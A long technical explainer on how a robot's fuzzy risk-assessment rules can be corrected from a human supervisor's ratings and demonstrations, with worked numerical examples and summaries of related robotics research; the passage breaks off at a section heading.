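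For a robot, anchoring would do the most damage at a gap, where the assessor's estimate is far too low and the supervisor is supposed to notice. A simple precaution is to ask for her rating before showing her the estimate and the rules. She can then revise her rating, and the software keeps both versions. This takes longer than clicking "agree". A quicker alternative is to hide the estimate in a random sample of cases, say one in ten. If her ratings differ more from the estimate in those cases than in the others, seeing the estimate is influencing her. Neither precaution removes her other biases, which need separate checks.

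Several parts of the dashboard would suit a robot: separate values for severity and likelihood, words next to the numbers, and a log of every disagreement. But a robot's situation can change within a second, while a building site stays the same as the expert thinks about it. The robot's description of its situation also comes from sensors that may be wrong, rather than from a person. And the 20 sliders are fixed, so an expert who sees a danger that none of them covers can raise the risk but can't enter the reason.

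Precision is also a problem. Over 300 pairs of ratings, the network's estimates differed from the experts' by 0.11 on average. That error is tolerable on a scale whose levels are 0.25 wide, but on Ertle's small robot it would exceed the whole range of permitted risks.

### When to ask

Collecting ratings continuously misses the least information. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, let people rate a game-playing program by moving a mouse up and down over a window, without clicking. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) gives the range as −1 to 1, whereas the older method TAMER allowed only −1, 0 and 1. Fifty untrained people each rated for ten minutes per game. In two maze games, the programs they trained succeeded more often than programs trained with an improved version of Deep TAMER, TAMER's successor, by up to 40 percentage points. The two methods also used the ratings differently, so the improvement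 can't be credited to the mouse alone. The sessions were also short, and a supervisor who has to watch a household robot all day will tire.

Asking at fixed intervals takes less work but misses most brief hazards. If the software prompts the supervisor to rate the current risk every 30 seconds, it has a one in fifteen chance of catching a two-second hazard. Asking after an incident gives the supervisor a concrete event to judge, but it finds only hazards that have already caused harm or a near miss, which is too late for rare and severe harms.

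The remaining option is to request a rating when the software's assessment is uncertain. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses novelty as the criterion. Its software shows a person a complete run only if it differs from earlier ones, and stops requesting judgements when no new kinds of run appear. Judging a whole run once takes little effort, but the software then has to work out which moment was dangerous.

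This approach is difficult with a hand-written rule base because the rules have no built-in measure of uncertainty. In the solvent example, the assessor's output doesn't show that a rule is missing. The software therefore needs a separate test for unfamiliar situations, such as checking whether the supervisor has ever rated this combination of attributes.

### ILeSiA: pausing at unfamiliar images

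In *ILeSiA*, Vanc, Franzese and colleagues (2024) built such a test for a robot arm with a camera near its gripper. A person first guides the arm through a task, such as picking up a peg or opening a small door on a test board. The arm then repeats the movement alone while the software checks the camera images. If the software classifies an image as risky or unfamiliar, it pauses the arm, and the supervisor labels the situation as safe or risky by pressing a key or a button on the robot. She can also stop the arm herself.

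The software shrinks each image to 64 × 64 grey pixels and compresses it into 12 numbers. It adds how far the task has progressed, because an open door is a fault at the start of the door-opening task and the desired result at the end. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from the similarity to known examples, then calculates two values. The first, μ, is the expected label, where 0 means safe and 1 means risky. The second, σ, is the uncertainty, which grows as the image becomes less like the labelled ones. The risk score is

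r = μ + σ

cut off at 0 and 1. The arm pauses if r exceeds 0.5.

In an example with invented numbers, a familiar safe image might have μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, so r = 0.2 and the arm continues. If a hand appears that the software has never seen, μ may stay at 0.1 while σ rises to 0.6, so r = 0.7 and the arm pauses. A known fault with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1 gives r = 0.9. The score combines danger and uncertainty, and has no separate term for severity. A household robot should report danger and uncertainty separately, because a known danger and an unfamiliar situation call for different questions.

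The researchers trained the system on 18 runs of three tasks, then tested it on 90 runs with known kinds of fault and 30 with new ones, such as hands or tangled cables in the picture. On known faults, its accuracy was between 92% and 99%, depending on the task. It detected 85 of 100 new faults, while an ordinary neural network detected 38. Its detection rate for new faults ranged from 74% for placing the peg to 92% for opening the door.

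In the test runs that Vanc and colleagues show in detail, the arm carried on despite the warnings, so the results show how well the software detects faults but not how often it would interrupt a supervisor. The tests were also done in a laboratory with steady lighting, where the camera saw nearly the same view every time. In a kitchen, almost every image would be new in some way, and the robot might pause constantly.

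If neither the software nor the supervisor raises a warning during a run, the system labels every image from that run as safe. A supervisor who looks away at the wrong moment therefore teaches the system that a dangerous scene is harmless. It would be safer to leave those images unlabelled until she confirms that she was watching.

### Choosing the question as well as the moment

In ILeSiA, the supervisor always answers the same question. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) introduces adaptive feedback selection, in which software chooses both the situation to ask about and the form of the question. The robot can ask whether an action is acceptable, which of two actions is safer, or how bad an unacceptable action is. It can also ask the person to correct its action or demonstrate a safe one. The software converts every answer into one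 of three labels, "no", "mild" or "severe" side effect, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. These penalties change the robot's behaviour directly, without producing a risk rule.

The software chooses situations by sorting them into groups with similar features, such as "grass with a puddle", and comparing its predictions with the supervisor's answers. For example, if it predicted that all four possible actions in one place were harmless and the supervisor calls one of them unacceptable, the group containing that place gets a larger share of the next questions. Every group still gets at least one question.

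To choose the form of the question, the software gives each format a score:

score = ψ / (V × C) + √(log t / n)

Here ψ is the probability that the person will answer in this format, C is the effort of answering, and V is the gap remaining after learning between the answers and the software's predictions. The second term favours formats the robot has seldom tried, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of answers received in that format. The robot asks in the format with the highest score.

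In simulations with artificial answers, corrections reduced side effects with the fewest questions, but they require somebody to watch all the time. Simple approval needed many more questions. Ranking two actions was less effective on its own, perhaps partly because the software marks the chosen action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable, even if both are safe or both are dangerous. When both are dangerous, the software therefore misses a hazard.

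The journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), adds a study in which 30 people taught a real robot arm. The arm had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting the objects on a table. Hitting something fragile with the toy counted as mild, and hitting it with the box as severe. Each participant tried four ways of choosing the questions:

| Method | Average penalty | Workload (1 to 7) |
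|---|---|---|
| Adaptive situations and formats | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| An earlier method that adapts only the format | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive situations, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Random situations, adaptive formats | 11.55 | 2.26 |

Choosing situations at random tripled the penalty, and relying on demonstrations nearly tripled it. The 1.17-point lead over the earlier method is less certain, because the standard error of the adaptive method's average is 1.21. Workload differed little between formats. The only clear difference was between approval, the easiest at 2.11, and demonstration, the hardest at 2.62.

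Participants also rated how well the robot's choice of situations matched their own idea of what was important. The average was 3.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint. This looks like mild disagreement, though *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* presents it as a sign of agreement. The mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, since a robot may have good reasons to ask about situations that seem obvious to a person.

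To find gaps, the software forms groups from features that the researchers selected, so better questions can't make up for a missing feature. In these tests, the features included everything that mattered, such as fragility. If the object table did not record which objects are fragile, the vase and the cardboard box would end up in the same group. The answers would seem contradictory, and the robot couldn't learn the difference. An engineer could use such contradictions as a hint that an attribute is missing.

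### A rating refers to the past

A supervisor needs time to notice a danger, judge it and enter a number. Suppose a robot drives towards a child at 0.5 metres per second. When it is two metres away, the supervisor decides that the risk is 0.8, but she enters the rating two seconds later, when the robot is one metre away. If the software pairs the rating with the current situation, it learns that the risk is 0.8 at one metre, and a rule in which risk falls with distance will rate two metres as safer than she meant. When the robot drives away from the child, the software instead pairs a judgement made at one metre with a distance of two metres, which causes false alarms.

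Zhang and colleagues corrected for the delay by shifting every rating back by a fixed time. They tested themselves and settled on two seconds for a bowling game and one second for the two maze games. The robot travels half a metre in the one second between these values, so a delay measured in one task may be wrong for another. The delay also varies between people. In the fastest of the three games, participants with quicker reflexes tended to train better programs.

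TAMER instead spreads each rating over a period. As *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the software assumes a probability distribution for the person's reaction delay and gives each earlier moment a share of the rating based on how likely the person was to be reacting to it. Deep TAMER treats all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. If the software works in one-second steps, the last second before the rating gets 21% and each of the three seconds before that gets 26%. For the robot approaching the child, a rating entered at one metre is spread over distances from 1.1 to 3 metres. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that allowing for a random delay helped even when the assumed distribution differed from the true one.

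Spreading works reasonably well when a situation changes slowly, but less well when danger appears suddenly. If a toddler runs round a corner one second before the supervisor presses the key, 79% of the rating goes to moments when the corridor was still empty. The software may then learn that empty corridors are dangerous.

Pausing avoids most of this, because the supervisor rates a still image and can take as long as she likes. A pause has no side effects in a simulation, but a real robot may not be able to stop safely, for instance while holding a pan of hot oil. It is then better to record the run and replay it afterwards. Even in a replay, it can be hard to tell exactly when a danger began. In runs with a fault, Vanc and colleagues preferred to train only on images that the supervisor had explicitly labelled, because they couldn't determine where the fault started or ended.

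A supervisor can also combine live ratings with replay. She presses a button when something worries her, and the press only has to be accurate enough for her to find the scene again. In the replay, she could pause when the robot is three, two and one metres from the child and rate each distance, which would give the rule's distance function three points instead of one.

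## Turning ratings into rules by reinforcement learning

Voos and Ertle proposed that a supervisor enter risk ratings while a robot runs and that software use them to correct the rule base. Nobody appears to have published a test of this method. Ertle, Voos and Söffker (2010) again proposed it as future work in *Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots using an Active Integrated Approach*. Ertle then studied other kinds of learning, and one of the open tasks he lists is having a robot ask its user about unfamiliar objects. Åbo Akademi University's *Learning and assessing risks for enhancing dependability of autonomous socio technical systems* is a plan for robots that keep improving their own risk assessment, and it has no results so far.

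Several research groups have built parts of the loop. The robot arm of Vanc and colleagues learns a risk score from a supervisor's labels, but it has no rules. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a drone's runs and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The software stores the drone's state at every stop and raises an alarm when the drone later comes close to one of these states. The researchers designed it to work with as few as 25 unsafe examples and used it in 30 real flights to make a drone's controller more cautious. It has no rules either, so an engineer investigating an alarm finds only a similar state from an earlier run. *A Fuzzy Controller With Supervised Learning Assisted Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ye, Yung and Wang, 2003) adjusts fuzzy rules by reinforcement learning, but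 its simulated robot learns from collisions instead of ratings.

The mathematics for joining these parts is standard, though its use for a supervisor's risk ratings remains untested.

### A rule base as a weighted average

Suppose the rule base has several fuzzy rules about one kind of harm. In a situation s, the assessor's output is

R(s) = w₁(s)q₁ + w₂(s)q₂ + … = Σ wᵢ(s)qᵢ

The rule value qᵢ is the risk that rule i would give if it alone applied. The rule strength wᵢ(s) is the degree to which rule i's condition holds in s, divided by the sum of these degrees over all the rules, so that the strengths sum to 1. In the earlier example of a robot near a person, strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 and values of 0.75 and 0.25 give an output of 0.55.

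Because the output is an average, a mild rule can lower the result even when a serious rule also applies. If a poisoning rule with a value of 0.6 and a collision rule with a value of 0.015 both had a strength of 0.5, the result would be about 0.31, although the danger of a collision doesn't make poison safer. Engineers should therefore keep a separate average for each kind of harm and add the results, as Ertle's small robot does with its crisp rules. This is another reason for the supervisor to state which harm she means, since the software has to correct the right average.

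### From a rating to a new rule value

Let h be the supervisor's rating of situation s. The assessor's error is h − R(s), and a common way to measure how bad an error is, whatever its sign, is half its square:

E = ½(h − R(s))²

The software can change the rule values to make E smaller. To find the direction, it takes the derivative of E with respect to each value. Since R(s) changes by wᵢ(s) when qᵢ changes by 1, the derivative is −wᵢ(s)(h − R(s)). Moving each value a small step in the opposite direction gives the update

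qᵢ := qᵢ + a·wᵢ(s)·(h − R(s))

The learning rate a, usually between 0 and 1, sets the size of each update. A rating above the assessor's estimate raises the values of all the rules that applied, and a rating below it lowers them. The more strongly a rule applied, the more its value changes, and a rule with zero strength keeps its value. If the supervisor enters severity and probability separately, the software can store two values per rule and apply the same formula to each.

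Engineers call this formula the delta rule. Ye and colleagues used a version of it in the part of their work they call supervised learning, which means learning from correct answers. That name suits this step better than "reinforcement learning".

Reinforcement learning can be made to fit this task, but it wastes information. Voos and Ertle described risk with five terms: ZERO, SMALL, MEDIUM, LARGE and V LARGE. The assessor's action could be to choose one of these terms, and its reward could be the negative distance between the term's value and the supervisor's rating. Suppose the terms stand for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the assessor chooses MEDIUM, and the supervisor's rating is 0.75. The reward is −0.25, which doesn't indicate whether SMALL or LARGE would have been better, so the learner has to try one of them in a later run. The delta rule uses the rating itself, so it adjusts in the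 right direction immediately.

### Two ratings for the solvent

Ertle's small robot has no rule about toxic substances near people. Suppose an engineer adds two, "near" and "medium", for when the robot carries something toxic. The example is invented, except for the robot's risk limit of 0.1. "Near" applies at full strength when the person is one square away, and "medium" at four squares. In between, the strengths change evenly with distance, so at two squares they are 2/3 and 1/3. Both rules' values start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The example ignores the collision rule's small contribution.

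The robot carries the solvent past a person at two squares, and the supervisor enters 0.6. The update gives

near: 0 + 0.5 × 2/3 × (0.6 − 0) = 0.2
medium: 0 + 0.5 × 1/3 × (0.6 − 0) = 0.1

The new estimate at two squares is 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.167. This is still far below the supervisor's 0.6 but above the limit of 0.1, so one rating is enough to keep the planner from using that position again.

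The same rating also changed the risk estimate at a distance of four squares, which nobody rated. Only "medium" applies there, so the estimate is now 0.1, which the robot treats as intolerable. If "medium" is the outermost rule, every position farther away also gets 0.1, and the robot has no tolerable position while a person is on the floor. A third rule for "far", with a value of 0, would prevent this.

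When the supervisor sees the robot stuck four squares from the person, she enters 0. The value of "medium" falls to 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.05, and the position becomes acceptable. At three squares, where the strengths are 1/3 and 2/3, the estimate is exactly 0.1. The robot may not go there, but any further reduction would allow it. A planner that switches between "allowed" and "forbidden" after every rating is hard to supervise. *Learning Failure Prevention Skills for Safe Robot Manipulation* (2023) describes a hand-written rule that addresses this problem with separate thresholds for switching its risk warning on and off. For the solvent, the robot could forbid a position at 0.1 and allow it again only when the estimate falls below 0.08.

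If the supervisor keeps entering 0.6 at two squares and 0 at four, "near" approaches 0.9 and "medium" approaches 0. These values reproduce both ratings, but the straight line between the two rules also implies a risk of 0.9 at one square and 0.3 at three. Ertle and colleagues suggested the same kind of interpolation for plastic near a stove, with certain melting on contact and safety at 50 centimetres. Interpolation is a reasonable first guess, but the supervisor should see what it implies. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recommend that training software display how an expert's guidance has changed the model. This is easy with fuzzy rules, because the screen can list the changed values after each rating and mark the positions that have become forbidden or allowed.

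### Starting values and the learning rate

If a new rule starts at 0, the robot treats the situation as harmless until somebody objects. An engineer could start it at 1 instead, but the robot would then avoid people completely when carrying the solvent until the supervisor relaxed the rule. With a learning rate of 0.5, four ratings of 0 at four squares bring "medium" from 1 down to about 0.06. Giving four ratings is little work compared with the harm a missed hazard could do, though the work increases with the number of rules.

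A vision-language model, a neural network that processes both images and text, can also supply a first guess. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) starts with such a guess and adjusts it using videos of people doing tasks safely. The result is a relative measure of risk, so an engineer would still need ratings to place it on the scale from 0 to 1.

The learning rate determines how much a single rating changes a rule's value. Suppose the supervisor presses the wrong key and enters 0.6 for a harmless scene in which one rule applies fully. With a = 0.5, the rule's value jumps from 0 to 0.3 and the robot stops using the position. With a = 0.05, the value rises only to 0.03 and the robot's behaviour doesn't change. But if the scene really is dangerous, the lower rate takes four ratings to raise the value above 0.1, and the robot may repeat the dangerous action in the meantime. One compromise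 is to use a high rate for upward corrections and a low rate for downward ones. When the ratings vary, the values will then settle above the average rating, which causes some false alarms.

### Changing a value, splitting a condition or adding a rule

The update formula changes only the rule values. It can't correct a rule whose condition is wrong, and it can't create a rule that doesn't exist. To decide what to do, an engineer can look at the pattern of errors that remain after a number of ratings:

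| Pattern in the ratings | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| They agree with each other but not with the assessor | A wrong rule value | Keep updating the value |
| The assessor stays too low at some distances and too high at others | One condition covers situations with different risks | Split the condition |
| No rule about this kind of harm applies | A missing rule | Add a rule |
| Situations that look identical in the log get very different ratings | A missing attribute, or an inconsistent supervisor | Add the attribute, or ask her again |

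The solvent is an example of a case that needs a split. Suppose the supervisor rates the risk at 0.6 at both one square and two, because the fumes are equally bad at those distances, and at 0 at four squares. No pair of values for "near" and "medium" reproduces all three ratings. The values that minimize the squared error are about 0.69 for "near" and 0.04 for "medium", which give 0.47 at two squares. More ratings of the same kind won't improve the fit, so the assessor will remain too high at one square and too low at two.

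The engineer can fix this by adding a rule, "close", that applies fully at two squares. If its value starts at 0.47, the current estimate for that distance, adding it doesn't change the robot's behaviour. After that, a rating at two squares affects only "close", and the three values can move to 0.6, 0.6 and 0. However, each rule's value is now learned from fewer situations. With ten rules for ten distances, the supervisor would have to rate every distance separately.

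Ye and colleagues note that learning both a rule's condition and its value by reinforcement is difficult, partly because after a bad result the software can't easily determine whether the wrong rule applied or the right rule had the wrong value. They avoided the problem by fixing the conditions before reinforcement learning began. For risk rules, an engineer could do the same and review the conditions only when enough errors have accumulated to show a pattern.

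Adding a rule raises a different difficulty, which is choosing its attributes. When no rule covers the solvent's toxicity, the software has to detect the gap and propose a new rule, or it will update the collision rule instead. The table lists the solvent as flammable, liquid, toxic and an obstacle, and a single rating doesn't show which attribute or combination of attributes, out of 15 possibilities, makes it dangerous to people.

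More ratings can narrow down which attributes make a scene dangerous. If the supervisor gives 0 to a bottle of water near a person, "liquid" alone isn't sufficient. A rating of 0 for a stack of paper rules out "flammable". "Toxic" remains, along with combinations such as "toxic and liquid", and the supervisor would have to rate a toxic solid to separate those. Decision trees, which Ertle trained on demonstrations, select attributes automatically when there are enough examples. With one rating, it is faster to ask the supervisor why she considers the scene dangerous.

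Some fuzzy systems create rules automatically. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) cites many of them, including DENFIS, a 2002 system for predicting time series. A simple criterion is to add a rule when no existing condition holds to a degree of at least, say, 0.3. The software must check this before it divides the degrees by their total. After the division, a rule that barely applies has a strength of 1 if no other rule applies, so the software can no longer tell that a rule is missing.

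### When the robot can't perceive the difference

Suppose the robot sometimes carries a closed bottle of solvent and sometimes an open bucket of it, and the object table has a single entry for both. At two squares from a person, the supervisor rates the bottle at 0.05 and the bucket at 0.6 (these numbers are invented too). The software records both ratings for the same situation, and with a low learning rate, its estimate settles near their average.

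The average depends on how often each container appears. If they are equally common, it is about 0.33, and the robot refuses to carry even the closed bottle past anyone. If 19 out of 20 containers are closed, the average is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0775. This is below the limit, so the robot carries the open bucket past people as well, missing a hazard even though the supervisor rated every scene correctly.

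No choice of learning rate or starting value can solve this, because the rule receives the same input in both cases. Splitting the condition by distance doesn't help either. The robot needs an attribute such as "open" and a sensor or recognition module that can detect it. Until it has both, the safe choice is to use the highest rating for the recorded situation instead of the average and to accept the false alarms.

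### Delayed ratings and risks that lie ahead

Reinforcement learning is useful when the current situation has no rating. The supervisor may rate a run only at its end, or the engineers may want a warning several steps before a danger. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate for the current situation using the estimate for the next one.

Each rule gets a second value, vᵢ, and the forecast for a situation is V(s) = Σ wᵢ(s)vᵢ. When the robot moves from situation s to situation s′, the software applies the update

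vᵢ := vᵢ + a·wᵢ(s)·(c + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here c is the rating entered in s, or 0 if there was none, and γ is the discount factor. This rule differs from the delta rule only in using c + γV(s′) instead of the rating h. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error.

In an invented example, the robot picks up the solvent, enters a corridor and passes a child. The supervisor enters 0.6 for the last situation, and the run ends. A separate rule covers each of the three situations, all forecasts start at 0, a is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Over three identical runs, the forecasts develop as follows:

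| After run | Picking up the solvent | Entering the corridor | Passing the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.525 |

The warning moves back by one situation per run. After many runs, the forecasts approach 0.49, 0.54 and 0.6.

These numbers estimate the discounted sum of future ratings under the robot's present policy, so they differ from the risk of each situation, as in the earlier staircase example. The forecast for picking up a bottle of solvent is 0.49 only because this robot always goes to the corridor next.

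A sum can also exceed 1. With one update per second, if the robot takes ten seconds to pass the child and the supervisor's rating stays at 0.6, the forecast at the start is about 3.9. A robot that rushes past in two seconds at the same rating gets 1.14, so the careful robot appears more than three times as dangerous.

The forecast equals risk, meaning probability times severity, if γ is 1 and the signal is the severity of the harm that actually occurs at the end of a run, with 0 for a harmless run. For example, if one run in 20 ends with a burn of severity 0.1, the forecast approaches 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. But the software then needs accidents to learn from. Feldman and colleagues describe earlier methods of this type, which typically train in simulation and use a "safety critic" to predict the probability of a future failure.

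A robot like Ertle's has a planner that already predicts upcoming situations and adds up their risks, so it would count the same danger twice if the learned risk of each situation also included future danger. It is better to use the ratings to set the risk of individual situations, and to use temporal-difference learning only for consequences that the planner can't predict.

### Fuzzy rules that learned from collisions

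Most work on fuzzy rules and reinforcement learning concerns rules for behaviour. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) divides this work into two families. In the value-based family, which began with Glorennec's fuzzy Q-learning, each rule stores a value for every action, and the robot compares the weighted averages of these values. In the policy-gradient family, the software adjusts the rules directly so that actions with good results become more likely.

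Some of these systems also learn how much each rule should count. In *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Policy Represented by Fuzzy Rules* (2020), which controls the speed of a simulated car, every rule has an adjustable weight. For risk rules, such a weight would be low when the rule is unreliable, unlike the rule value, which is low when the situation is safe. If an unreliable rule is the only one that applies, dividing by the total cancels its weight, so the rule still determines the risk alone.

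Ye and colleagues give the most detailed example of a large fuzzy rule base learned in two stages. Their simulated robot was a cylinder with a radius of 20 centimetres and a ring of 24 distance sensors. They combined the front 15 sensors into five groups and classified each group's reading as "very near", "near" or "far". Five readings with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 rules, each with one output for speed and one for steering.

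In the first stage, a skilled operator steered the robot through virtual laboratories, and the software adjusted the rules to copy the steering. After 8,000 examples, the software's steering angle differed from the operator's by about 4 degrees. People don't always steer the same way in the same place, so some of the rules were wrong.

The second stage was meant to correct the rules by changing their outputs while keeping their conditions fixed. The robot drove through a simulated room full of obstacles until it hit something, which counted as a failure. Each rule had a trace, a number that rose when the rule applied and then faded, so a collision changed the rules used in the preceding steps as well as the last one. Another part of the software learned to predict failure, and the temporal-difference error in its predictions was the training signal. After each collision, the robot went back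 four steps, turned round and continued, until it had taken at most 100,000 steps in total.

The robot also added random changes to its steering and speed, with larger changes after a bad result. With neither this exploration nor the operator's examples, it got trapped. In some trials it drove back and forth along one line, and in others it crept around a single obstacle. With exploration, it usually escaped these loops, although the researchers once had to move it by hand after it had circled 20 times. Because of the random changes, paths close to an obstacle often ended in a collision, so the robot also learned to keep its distance.

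The researchers tested the finished rules in simulated laboratories that the robot hadn't trained in. They repeated one route 1,000 times at each of several levels of sensor noise. Even when the typical error was 60% of the true distance, the robot reached its goal without a collision in most runs. They did not test the rules on a real robot.

Two features of this work would carry over to risk ratings. The robot learned from human examples first, which reduced blind trial and error considerably, and fixed conditions kept the second stage manageable. The training signal would be harder to transfer. A simulator detects collisions automatically, but it gives no signal for a dangerous bottle of solvent next to a child unless somebody rates the scene or models poisoning. The robot also learned to output speeds and steering angles rather than risk ratings. The software's forecast of failure is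 closer to a risk assessment, but it covers only collisions and depends on how the robot drives.

### Using the rating as a reward

Researchers have studied using human ratings to train behaviour much more often than using them to correct risk values. Retzlaff and colleagues list evaluative feedback as one of four ways people teach a reinforcement learner, along with advice on actions, preferences and demonstrations. Methods for evaluative feedback differ mainly in what they assume a rating means.

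TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats feedback as a judgement of the robot's action. The software learns to predict the feedback the trainer would give each action in each situation, and the robot takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. If driving past a child while carrying hot coffee has predicted feedback of −0.8 and waiting has −0.1, the robot waits. TAMER doesn't add up future feedback, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the consequences.

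The predictor inside TAMER resembles the risk assessor, since both learn a person's judgements as correct answers. However, a risk rating applies to a situation, so the planner can use it for any action that leads there, whereas TAMER's feedback applies to an action. A low score in TAMER may also be unrelated to danger, for example if the trainer thinks the robot is too slow.

*Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) distinguishes TAMER's approach, called interactive shaping, from two alternatives. One treats feedback as a set of categories and allows for different habits among teachers. Some teachers only praise good actions and others only criticize bad ones, so silence can mean disapproval or approval, and a risk supervisor's silence may also mean that she is absent.

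The other alternative is to treat feedback as policy-dependent, as the COACH method of 2017 does. COACH assumes that people judge an action by comparing it with the robot's usual behaviour. For example, a trainer might praise a robot for passing the child at one metre when it used to pass at half a metre. A month later, when the robot usually keeps two metres away, the trainer might criticise it for passing at one. COACH correctly interprets these reactions as "better than usual" and "worse than usual". If a program treated them as fixed values for the distance of one metre, they would contradict each other.

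If the supervisor gives a scene a low risk rating because the robot has improved, the rule learns that a distance of one metre is safe. Her instructions should therefore ask how dangerous the scene is, regardless of the robot's earlier behaviour.

Rating-based reinforcement learning, which White and colleagues tested with volunteers, uses ratings of whole clips. As *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes the task, a person assigns each run to one of n levels. With no other reward available, the software learns both a reward for individual actions and a policy that earns a high total reward.

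The software predicts a reward for every step of a clip and adds these up. According to *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it then rescales the totals within each batch of clips so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It sets the boundaries between levels so that the predicted number of clips in each level matches the number the person put there, and adjusts the rewards until each clip tends to fall into the level the person gave it.

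Rescaling makes this method unsuitable for setting risk values. If three clips have totals of −3, −2 and −1, the totals become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do totals of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. A robot can learn good behaviour from the order alone, but the planner's decisions depend on whether a risk is above or below 0.1.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) points out that the original method also ignores how far apart the levels are, because its error measure treats every level as a separate category. If a clip belongs to level 5 and the software gives that level a probability of 60%, the penalty is the same whether the other 40% goes to level 4 or to level 1. For risk, confusing "deadly" with "harmless" is much worse than confusing it with "very dangerous". The paper therefore adds a version that predicts the rating as a number. With squared errors, the penalty for predicting 4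 instead of 5 is 1, and the penalty for predicting 1 is 16. The delta rule also takes the distance between levels into account.

Other successors change different parts of the method. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* also uses the rated clips to train the policy directly, pushing it further from the behavior in low-rated clips. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the human rater with a vision-language model, which saves human effort.

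### A supervisor who changes over time

The update formula treats each rating as a correct answer, but the person behind it also learns and forgets. Popolo, De Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Collaboration for Industry 4.0*, a paper for the ESREL safety conference, model this for a worker next to a collaborative robot. Their formula combines the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in which memory fades exponentially, with a bonus for the robot's support. In simplified notation, the worker's level of learning after time t is

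A(t) = A₀ · e^(−λt) · (1 + k·e^(−μt))

A₀ is the initial level, λ is the speed of forgetting, k is the strength of the robot's support, and μ is the speed at which this support loses its effect. In the researchers' example, k is 1, so the robot doubles the worker's level at the start.

The paper describes human feedback and mutual adaptation, but its formula covers only the worker's side. The robot doesn't learn from ratings, and the researchers report no experiment. The formula also conflicts with their conclusion that people and robots continue to improve together. Both exponential terms shrink, so the worker's level falls towards zero even if the robot is helpful and the worker practises every day.

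With a learning rate of 0.5, the supervisor's new rating accounts for half of a fully applicable rule's value, but for less than 2% after five more ratings. The rules therefore follow her most recent standard, whether it has become better informed or merely more relaxed.

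## Learning readable rules from labelled demonstrations

The updates described so far change the number in a risk rule, but an engineer still has to write its condition. An algorithm can also derive the condition if a person stages and labels safe and nearly dangerous situations. Ertle, Tokic and colleagues (2012) tried this in *Towards Learning of Safety Knowledge from Human Demonstrations*. In their experiments, a person handled the objects and no robot took part.

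### Four steps from a hazard to a rule

The procedure starts once engineers have identified a hazard and judged its risk too high. To plan the demonstration, they list the measurements that distinguish danger from safety, choose how the supervisor will enter labels, and work out how to show the hazard without causing an accident. If the robot can't measure something that matters, such as whether a solvent bottle is open, there is no point in continuing.

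In the second step, the person gives the demonstration and labels the risky moments as precisely as possible. If the labelling is sloppy, similar situations get different labels and the algorithm can't separate them. In the third step, engineers read the learned rule and correct it, which Ertle and colleagues considered mandatory at least for severe hazards. Finally, the engineers integrate the rule into the robot's software.

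### Why examples have to encircle the hazard

A person can teach a robot about kitchen fires by demonstrating what leads up to one, without starting a fire. For example, she moves a plastic bowl towards a hot plate, presses a key when the bowl gets too close, and takes it away before it melts. The robot therefore learns a limit some distance from where harm occurs, and that distance is a safety margin.

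The supervisor has to approach the hazard from every side, which Ertle and colleagues call encircling it. Suppose a bowl melts within 20 centimetres of the plate's centre (all numbers here are invented). On the left, she labels distances above 40 centimetres as safe and those from 40 down to 30 as risky. On the right, she shows only safe positions, from 50 centimetres outwards. The algorithm has no examples between 30 centimetres on the left and 50 on the right. Many decision-tree programs put the boundary halfway between neighbouring examples, which here is 10 centimetres to the right of the centre. The learned rule would then rate a bowl 15 centimetres to the right as safe, even though it would melt there.

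If she also labels the positions from 40 to 30 centimetres on the right as risky, the examples on both sides of the middle are labelled risky. The rule then covers the middle too, although nobody has put a bowl there, and the margin is about 20 centimetres on each side. The width of the margin depends entirely on when she presses the key, so a nervous demonstrator causes more false alarms and a confident one leaves less room for error.

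Software can help choose the demonstrations. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) used a Gaussian process to estimate where a forbidden region lies and to pick the start and goal of the next demonstration. In simulations and on hardware, this method located unknown constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random.

*DEMONSTRATE* (2025) describes a way to learn without unsafe demonstrations. Software generates random alternatives to a safe demonstration and keeps those that score better, for instance because the path is shorter. If the demonstrator chose the best permitted path, every alternative that scores better must break a constraint, so the software can use it as an unsafe example. But people also take detours out of habit, and the software would then learn a hazard that doesn't exist.

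### The ironing and stacking experiments

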